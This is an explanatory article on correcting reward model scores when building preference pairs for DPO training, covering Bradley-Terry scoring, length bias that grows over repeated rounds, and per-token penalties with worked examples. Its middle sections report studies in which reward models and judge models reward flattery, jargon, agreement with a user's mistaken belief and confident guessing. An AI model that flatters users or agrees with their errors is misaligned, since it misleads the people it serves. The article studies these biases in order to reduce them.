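# Correcting reward model scores when building preference training data

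## How preference pairs are made from reward model scores

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in several stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives a model its knowledge and fluency, and supervised fine-tuning on example conversations teaches it to answer questions. Preference training then teaches it to give good answers rather than merely acceptable ones. Developers take two answers to the same prompt, label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train the model to favour the chosen one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

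The labels can come from people, who find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade a single answer accurately, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*. But asking people about every new batch of answers is too expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer by how good people would find it. Those scores decide the labels. They also reflect things other than quality, such as length, and the policy learns those too. Some developers therefore adjust the scores, or filter the pairs, before training on them.

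### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Dong and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on public collections of comparisons made by humans and AI.

Those comparisons contain winners and losers but no scores. To get from one to the other, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of answer 1 beating answer 2 depends on the difference between their strengths:

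P(1 beats 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. This loss is large when the model scores the loser above the winner, and training then moves the two scores towards the right order. When the winner already leads by a wide margin, training changes the scores very little.

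The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because (r1 + 5) − (r2 + 5) = r1 − r2. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, because both imply the same preference probabilities. So an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) make this point about all reward models of this type. Their own model avoids the problem because they trained it to predict human ratings on a fixed scale from 0 to 4.

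A correction has to lower the scores of some answers to a prompt more than others, because subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves the differences between them unchanged. With a Bradley-Terry scorer, a rule such as "keep only answers that score above 2" also has no consistent meaning across prompts.

### From candidates to a trained policy

The current policy samples N candidate answers to a prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward model scores each candidate. The highest scorer becomes the chosen answer and the lowest scorer becomes the rejected one, and the two form a preference pair. Keeping the highest scorer is known as best-of-N, which developers also use without any training to get a better answer from an existing model.

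Suppose N is 5 and the candidates look like this. The numbers are invented, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

| Candidate | Length (tokens) | Reward model score | Label without correction |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | unused |
| B | 180 | 2.3 | unused |
| C | 420 | 2.9 | chosen |
| D | 300 | 1.1 | unused |
| E | 90 | 0.6 | rejected |

C is the chosen answer and E is the rejected one. Their reward gap is 2.3 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 91% chance that a person would prefer C. C is also 330 tokens longer than E, and the pair doesn't show whether C scored higher because it was more helpful, longer, or both. Length alone doesn't determine the scores, since D is longer than A and B but scores below both. But C scores only 0.6 points higher than B, and is 240 tokens longer.

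Developers then train the policy on many thousands of such pairs, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Earlier practice was to run reinforcement learning against the reward model: push the policy towards high scores, and charge it for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal and worked out what the best possible policy would look like. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where β sets the price of drifting, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward of an answer through the policy itself:

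r = β · log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref is the reference model's. The last term would be very expensive to compute. Fortunately it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as the constant 5 did above. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

Loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

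The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected answer. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model.

This loss does not include the reward model's scores. Once C is labeled "chosen" and E "rejected", DPO treats the pair the same way whether their scores differed by 2.3 points or 0.1.

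After training, the developers generate new candidates with the improved policy, score them with the same reward model, build new pairs and train again. Dong and colleagues ran three such rounds with 20,000 prompts each. They repeated the process because a fixed data set covers only a small part of what a policy can produce, and the policy's responses soon differ so much from those in the old pairs that further training on those pairs helps little.

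The number of candidates and the type of scorer vary. Wang and colleagues scored 10 candidates per prompt. The experiments in *BEACON* (2025), a method for reducing the computation used in sampling, scored 16 and dropped any prompt whose candidates all received the same score. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the scores come from a reward model that uses written grading criteria, but each pair still consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates. Developers also currently use this recipe for released models, such as the family of Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026). In the single round the paper describes, the developers sampled four answers per prompt, paired the best with the worst, and ran DPO on about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. Their scorer was a general-purpose language model instructed to rate helpfulness from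 1 to 10, or safety from 1 to 5, whereas older pipelines used a trained reward model.

### Why repetition amplifies a small bias

Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and some error. Random error will favour a long answer on one prompt and a short one on the next, so most of it averages out over thousands of pairs. A systematic error, such as scoring long answers even slightly too high, remains. The chosen answers will then be longer than the rejected ones on average, and the policy will learn to write longer answers.

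Repeating the process compounds the effect. The second round's candidates come from a policy that already writes longer answers, and the unchanged scorer is again biased towards the longer ones. If each round made answers 5% longer, three rounds would make them 16% longer, and no step in the loop would correct the increase. Taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of many candidates probably strengthens the effect, because a larger sample contains more extreme answers that could be selected because of the scoring error.

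Even a small length bias can lead to longer answers. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and found an average of only 0.06 for their own reward model (in the invented example above it is 0.53). The policy they trained still wrote significantly longer answers than the model they started from. When they used UltraRM-13B instead, a reward model with an average correlation of 0.19, the final answers were about 14% longer still. They conclude that iterative training amplifies length bias, but the two reward models differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that, without any correction, answer length rose quickly with each round, and by the third the average answer was about three times as long as GPT-4's.

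Some of this growth comes from DPO itself. The experiments in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used fixed data sets, with no repetition, and the trained models still wrote longer answers on average than both the chosen and the rejected answers they had trained on. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. So a modest length difference in the pairs may turn into a larger one in the model's answers.

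Traits other than length can build up in the same way. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical and effusive tone, and then trained them with DPO over several cycles. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, both of these traits grew stronger, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared, even though the chosen answers still came from the latest model. The experiment used no reward model, and its choice of pairs guaranteed a constant preference for the trait, so it provides little evidence about how strong a scorer's bias must be to have the same effect. But continuing from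 the previous cycle's weights resembles common practice, and Dong and colleagues did the same to save time.

Training on pairs made from reward model scores does not always make answers longer. Wang and colleagues took a model they had already trained on human-rated pairs and added a round of DPO on newly sampled and scored answers. Its average answer length fell slightly, from 1,532 characters to 1,492. Their reward model predicts verbosity as a separate rating, which they left out of the score they used to rank candidates. One extra round is a weak test, but it suggests that the growth in length depends heavily on the scorer.

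### Telling better answers from longer ones

To test whether training has improved a policy, developers often use a strong language model to judge the policy's answers against another model's. The policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The judge may well share the reward model's bias toward longer answers, in which case a policy that has only become wordier will appear to have improved.

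*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how seriously answer length could skew results on AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 judges each model against a baseline, also a version of GPT-4. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

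Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term represents the overall difference in strength between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off for large differences. After all three terms are fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is computed from the other two.

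The adjustment narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in common, that improvement falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Results for individual models can change a lot; one early version of GPT-4 with short answers went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

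The repeated pipeline still looks worthwhile when judged by length-controlled win rate. Dong and colleagues report 10.2% for their model after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after ordinary DPO on a fixed data set and 31.3% after three rounds of their own method, so the gains did not come only from longer answers. The uncorrected model in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* did much worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 12% by round three, far below its raw win rate.

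The measure removes the effect of length but not any bias the judge has toward lists, flattery or a confident tone. It may also remove too much. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the effect of length on win rates to the amount of information in an answer, as distinct from qualities such as correctness and consistency. Sometimes the user needed that extra information, and a model that supplied it would lose credit for doing so.

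### Where a correction can act

Developers can intervene at four points between the candidates and the trained policy, and the example shows how they differ.

Developers can subtract a correction from each candidate's score before ranking. The simplest correction is a penalty for each token. DPO uses only the chosen and rejected labels, so a small correction may have no effect on a given prompt. Suppose candidate C has 420 tokens and scores 0.6 points higher than candidate B, which has 180. If the correction cuts C's lead by 0.5 points, C still wins by 0.1. If it cuts the lead by 0.7, B becomes the chosen answer, and the policy trains toward a 180-token answer instead of a 420-token one.

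Dataset builders can leave the scores unchanged and choose a different pair. Answers A and E are almost equally long, at 100 and 90 tokens, and their scores differ by 1.4 points. Training on that pair would teach the policy very little about length, but the policy would never see the highest-scoring answer.

Developers can build the pair of C and E as usual, then discard it because C is more than four times as long as E. If they do, the prompt contributes nothing to training. Liu and colleagues apply a similar rule to LLM-jp-4.

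Changing the training loss can alter what the policy learns from a preference pair without changing the pair or its labels. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* adds a length term to the DPO loss. Models trained this way wrote only slightly longer answers than the model they started from. *AIPO* (2024) also changes the loss to control length in repeated training, and mentions considering length when selecting pairs and cleaning the data as options for later work.

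The first three produce a corrected data set, which developers can inspect before training and can use with methods other than DPO. Changing the loss leaves the data unchanged, with C still marked as the better answer.

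## What reward models reward besides quality

Reward models sometimes score a wrong answer above a correct one because the wrong one looks better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is longer, opens with "Sure!", uses bold type, and attributes the colours to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. FsfairX, a reward model by Dong and colleagues, gave the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.016 points means the wrong answer has a 50.4% chance of being preferred, which is nearly a tie. But DPO doesn't use the size of the gap, so a pair built from these two scores would train the policy towards the wrong answer.

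### How a trait comes to earn points

A person comparing two answers may weigh correctness, clarity, tone and safety, but records only which answer won. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the reward model therefore gets a single label without the reasons behind it. If the winning answers in the training data are more often correct and also more often contain lists, a reward model can predict many of the winners by checking facts or, much more easily, by counting bullet points. The comparisons alone can't show whether people liked the correctness or the lists.

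In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a public data set used to train many open reward models. An answer was chosen 65.5% of the time when only it contained a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it contained technical jargon.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these figures into reward points. If a reward model had no information about two answers except that one contained a list, its best prediction would score that answer ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points higher. For jargon, the difference would be 0.18 points. A reward model with access to the whole text should add fewer points for these traits if it can detect the qualities that made those answers win. Where it can't detect them, it credits the list or the jargon instead.

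Sometimes people do prefer the unwanted trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how raters' preference for agreement affects the scores. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. When the user's prompt states a mistaken belief, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can change the gap between the two groups' scores. For each such pair, the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that they pick it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average of these log-odds equals the average lead in score that agreeing answers will have.

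Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so they score slightly lower on average. This happens because the average score depends on how strongly people prefer an answer as well as which answer they prefer.

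Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, reward models should be more sycophantic when trained on data in which the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

A correlation between a trait and the score isn't always an error. A correction that made score and length completely unrelated could, like the length-controlled win rate, remove credit that longer answers deserve for containing more useful information.

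Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, accept this point and use a narrower standard. Scores may still depend on length, but extra words that don't change an answer's correctness should not cause an incorrect answer to beat a correct one. This standard is easy to apply to school maths, where a solution can be short or long and still be correct, but much harder to apply to travel advice, where nobody can say exactly which sentences are padding.

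### Three ways to measure a bias

The simplest method is to collect answers to many prompts and compute the correlation between the trait and the score across all the answers. This pooled correlation can be badly misleading. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Peru and gets answers of 20, 30 and 40 tokens that score 1.0, 1.6 and 1.0. Another asks for a history of Peru and gets answers of 400, 500 and 600 tokens that score 4.0, 4.6 and 4.0. The pooled correlation between length and score is 0.95, but the correlation within each prompt is 0. The 3-point difference between the prompts may be meaningless, because a Bradley-Terry score contains an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

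Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so it makes more sense to compute the correlation within each prompt and then average. In the example, this within-prompt correlation is zero. Fein and colleagues calculated both versions for five reward models, using 64 candidates for each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and score was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. They also tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which they describe as global because it estimates the effect of length across prompts. It reduced the pooled figure to 0.04 but left the within-prompt figure at 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction, so a developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

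The within-prompt correlation has weaknesses too. It doesn't show whether longer candidates score higher because they are longer or because they are better. If the reward model favours length on some prompts and penalises it on others, the correlations can cancel out when averaged. The correlation also describes all the candidates, whereas the preference pair uses only the highest and lowest scorers. Suppose five of ten candidates flatter the user and score 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while the other five score 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The flattering answers average 1.8 and the others 2.1, so flattery correlates negatively with score. Yet the highest scorer flatters the user and the lowest scorer doesn't, so training on the pair encourages flattery.

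Shapira and colleagues derive the exact effect for best-of-N. Let U be the share of the policy's answers to the prompt that score no higher than a given answer. Keeping the best of N candidates then changes the frequency of a trait by

N · Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

where the trait is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger values of U^(N−1). With 2 candidates, every answer's rank counts. With 64, an answer that outscores 90% of the others contributes 0.9^63, or about 0.001, so almost everything depends on the very highest scorers.

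The most direct method is to build controlled pairs by changing only the trait in an answer, then check whether the score changes. In practice, researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it tends to change more than they asked. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare two rewrites. They first ask for a version with more of the trait, then ask for a rewrite of that version with the trait removed. Any general traces of rewriting should then appear in both.

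Controlled pairs come closest to showing that the trait itself causes the difference in score. But padding an answer may also make it less clear, so the two versions can still differ in quality. The pairs are also artificial, and a reward model's tendency to overscore extremely flattering answers has little effect if the policy never samples any.

All three methods use a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth (2026) argues in *Reward Bias Substitution* that results on this set can differ from results on the trained policy's answers.

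Researchers can also split a benchmark by whether the better answer has more or less of a trait. Shinoda and colleagues did this with RewardBench, a collection of prompts with one better and one worse answer. The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one, and 77.9% when it was the shorter one. That gap is large given that Dong and colleagues measured an average within-prompt correlation of only 0.06 between FsfairX's scores and length. Some of the gap may arise because the two groups contain different prompts, and one group may be harder. INF-ORM, a much larger reward model with 70 billion parameters, had accuracies of 96.7% and 95.7%, respectively.

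### A length bias that runs the other way

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model and four newer ones. The older one, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is based on a small language model called DeBERTa. Three of the newer ones belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI.

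The main length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, it paired one correct and one incorrect solution from up to 100 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Each reward model had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. Since both versions are correct, the success rate should stay about the same.

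The table shows these results next to the two kinds of correlation between length and score. The pooled correlations come from RewardBench 2 and the within-prompt correlations from AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
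| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose reflects the solution's length rather than its correctness. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model scored a wrong answer of ordinary length above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

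Neither correlation would have predicted this. All four newer models have a positive pooled correlation, and the three Skywork models also have a positive within-prompt correlation. Positive correlations would normally suggest a bias towards long answers. The tests used different prompts, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer who saw only the correlations and applied a standard length penalty to one of these models could worsen its existing error on maths.

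Fein and colleagues interpret the reversal as an overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size, base model and much else, and nobody trained the same model with and without the curation. Part of the drop may also come from the rewritten solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model stretching a solution to nearly three times its length may add confusing steps or small mistakes, which a good reward model should penalize.

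### Hedging, answer order and familiar style

Ideally, a reward model would score a plain correct answer highest, then a correct answer that expresses doubt, then a wrong answer that expresses doubt, and a confidently wrong answer lowest. Fein and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Adding this phrase to the correct answer made the reward models less accurate at scoring it above a wrong answer, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

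On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. The experiment tested only one hedging phrase, and reward models may respond differently to more specific doubts, such as a warning that a figure is probably out of date. Still, a policy trained on preference pairs built from these models' scores would probably learn to state its guesses as facts.

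The order of options in a question also affected the scores. Fein and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with the correct option in each position from A to D. On maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions had a standard deviation of 27.7 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B it was 7.6 points on the same questions and 0.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, and the newer models generally with it first. This bias seems less important for preference data than the others, because it only arises when a prompt contains a list of options.

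Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers written in the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers from 24 models and calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5, for example, resembles Qwen2.5's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward model's score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. But all five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

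It isn't clear how much of this is bias. Answers typical of Qwen2.5 may be better than answers typical of Llama 2, an older model whose style scored lower with all three Skywork models. The correlations are also pooled, so they have the weaknesses described above. If the bias is real, it should matter most to developers who mix candidates from several models, since candidates from a single model differ less in style.

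### How far reward models part from human judgement

A reward model that scores a trait higher isn't necessarily wrong, because people might prefer the trait too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore tested people and reward models on the same controlled pairs. They chose five traits: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each trait, they wrote or collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o produce the pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, then scored the pairs.

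On average across the traits, the reward models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. These results differed greatly between traits.

The reward models scored the longer version of an answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. The rewriting instruction had asked only for more length, so the longer answers were mostly padding, which people disliked. This is consistent with length being partly legitimate, since people may well welcome longer answers that contain more information. The result differs from the maths results, but these reward models belong to an earlier Skywork generation and the questions were everyday ones, so the direction of length bias seems to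 depend on both the reward model and the kind of question.

Jargon is the clearest example of a trait that reward models overvalue. In the Skywork training data, the answer with more jargon won slightly more than half the time. In the controlled pairs, people preferred the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. Jargon in the training data probably accompanied expertise, which people valued, and they disliked the jargon when expertise was equal. The reward models scored the jargon version higher 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often as people preferred it.

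The result for structure was different. The models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, the highest rate of all, but people favoured it about as often. The two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. It is hard to call the preference for lists a bias on these questions, and a correction against lists would have moved the scores away from what people wanted.

For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but often on different pairs, so the two disagreed about 41% of the time. For vagueness, they disagreed on more than half the pairs. The human judges for vagueness were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required knowledge of language research. They could presumably tell which version was the vague one.

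Some of the disagreement is also noise in the human judgements. The judges agreed with one another from 72% of the time for length to 86% for vagueness, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes have differed from the majority.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models favoured the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Pipelines like the one for LLM-jp-4 now use general-purpose models instead of reward models as scorers, but this may not remove the bias towards flattery.

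### Agreement with a user's mistake

In the pairs above, the sycophantic answers were warmer and more agreeable but not necessarily wrong. Shapira and colleagues studied the more harmful case, in which the user is mistaken and the answer either goes along with the mistake or corrects it. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer by asking, "Are you sure?"

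Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers generated for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. The correcting answers scored higher on the other 60 to 70%, so these reward models do not always favour agreement.

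The main weakness is how Shapira and colleagues produced the answers. In one system prompt (a standing instruction), they told the model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong. In another, they told it to put factual accuracy first. The two groups of answers probably differ in warmth, confidence and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for these other differences. Some of the 30 to 40% may therefore reflect a bias towards confident or encouraging language.

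Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which the answers differed only in the option they named. They selected questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With this change, the reward models scored the user's wrong option higher in 24% of cases for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for the AllenAI model and 63% for DeBERTa. The AllenAI model also did best when the user's suggestion was correct, scoring that option highest 99.6% of the time, so it seems to give a lot of weight to whatever the user says.

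Shapira and colleagues also tested whether their measurement predicts the effect of best-of-N selection. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, then ran best-of-N on new answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all prompts would partly hide both effects.

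## Subtracting a length penalty from the score

The simplest correction charges every answer for its length. The reward model gives answer y a score r, and developers subtract a fixed amount for each token:

adjusted score = r − λ|y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer and λ is the penalty strength. Developers then rank the candidates by adjusted score and build the preference pair as usual. The correction needs no new comparisons or extra reward model training. If the scores are stored, developers can re-rank the candidates with a new λ in seconds, though measuring its effect on the policy still takes a training run.

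### When a label reverses

Suppose answer 1 has a higher raw score than answer 2. After the penalty, its lead is

(r1 − r2) − λ(|y1| − |y2|)

so answer 1 loses its lead when λ(|y1| − |y2|) exceeds r1 − r2. That can only happen if answer 1 is longer. If it is shorter, the penalty increases its lead, and no value of λ will reverse the label.

The label reverses when λ exceeds the longer answer's score lead divided by the length gap. In the example with five candidates, C scores 2.3 points higher than E and is 330 tokens longer, so E overtakes it once λ passes 2.3 / 330, or about 0.007. C scores 0.6 points higher than B and is 240 tokens longer, so B overtakes it at 0.0025. As λ rises, the first labels to change are those where a much longer answer won narrowly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a narrow winner has close to a 50% chance of being preferred, so a weak penalty mostly breaks near-ties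 in favour of the shorter answer.

### The price of a token

λ is a price, in points of score per token. At λ = 0.003, an extra 100 tokens cost 0.3 points. A lead of 0.3 points corresponds to a 57% chance of winning, so an answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival must be good enough to win 57% of comparisons just to draw level. At λ = 0.02 the same 100 tokens cost 2 points, and the longer answer needs an 88% chance.

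A value of λ that worked in one pipeline is a poor guide for another, because its effect depends on the reward model's scale and the unit of length. If one model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the same λ has half the effect. Even among Bradley-Terry models, one trained for longer or on less noisy comparisons tends to produce bigger gaps between scores. A scorer that rates answers from 0 to 4, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, uses a different scale. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a penalty of 0.001 per character is about the same as 0.004 per token.

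The penalty per token is also the same on every prompt. Candidates for a factual question might differ by 20 tokens, or 0.08 points at λ = 0.004, which will rarely change the winner. Candidates for an essay might differ by 400 tokens, or 1.6 points, which often will. So the penalty mostly changes the winner on prompts with long answers that vary in length, which is probably also where extra length is most often useful. Fitted corrections, which estimate the effect of length from the scores, don't have to assume a constant penalty per token.

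### Five candidates at three strengths

The table gives the adjusted scores of the five candidates without a penalty, with a moderate one and with a severe one.

| Candidate | Length (tokens) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| B | 180 | 2.30 | 1.76 | −1.30 |
| C | 420 | 2.90 | 1.64 | −5.50 |
| D | 300 | 1.10 | 0.20 | −4.90 |
| E | 90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.20 |
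| Preference pair | | C over E | B over D | A over C |

At λ = 0.003, both answers in the pair change. B replaces C as the chosen answer because it is 240 tokens shorter. D replaces E as the rejected answer because its raw score is only 0.5 points higher than E's, while its penalty is 0.63 points larger (for 300 tokens against 90). The chosen answer used to be 330 tokens longer than the rejected one and is now 120 tokens shorter. The raw scores still support the new label, since B's is 1.2 points higher than D's.

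At λ = 0.02, the answer with the best raw score becomes the rejected one. The reward model scored C 0.9 points above A, which implies that a person would prefer C 71% of the time, and DPO will now train the policy to make answers like C less likely. If the reward model was right about C, the pair teaches the opposite of what people want. (C is also 4.2 times as long as A, so a length-ratio filter might discard the pair.)

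Between these values, the pair changes in jumps. D replaces E as the rejected answer at λ = 0.0024, B replaces C as the chosen one at 0.0025, and A replaces B at 0.00375. The pair then stays A over D until λ reaches 0.015. Above 0.14, only length matters, so the chosen answer is E, which is the shortest of the five and has the worst raw score.

### How many labels change across a data set

A developer choosing λ would like to know how many labels it will reverse in a whole data set. There is a neat answer if the score gaps and length gaps between pairs of answers follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, as they roughly might for two candidates drawn at random. The share of reversed labels is then

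arccos(c) / π

where c is the correlation between the raw and the adjusted score gap. The formula comes from a piece of geometry. Two normal quantities with correlation c behave like measurements of one random arrow along two directions, with an angle θ between them such that cos θ = c. A label reverses when the two measurements have opposite signs, which happens when the arrow points into either of two wedges of width θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ out of a full circle of 2π, a share of θ/π.

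Suppose the score gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point, the length gaps one of 100 tokens, and the correlation between them is 0.4. Then

c = (1 − 40λ) / √(1 − 80λ + 10,000λ²)

and different penalties have these effects:

| λ (per token) | Labels reversed | Correlation of adjusted score gap with length gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.002 | 6% | 0.21 |
| 0.004 | 13% | 0.00 |
| 0.008 | 26% | −0.40 |
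| 0.01 | 32% | −0.55 |
| 0.02 | 47% | −0.87 |

A penalty of 0.004 removes the correlation with length and reverses about 13% of the labels. This neutral penalty equals the original correlation times the standard deviation of the score gaps, divided by the standard deviation of the length gaps. Whatever the original correlation, doubling the neutral penalty, here to 0.008, produces a preference for short answers exactly as strong as the original preference for long ones. The margin for error is therefore fairly small. A developer who guesses λ and sets it at two and a half times the neutral value reverses nearly a third of the labels and ends up with a stronger length bias than before, now toward short answers.

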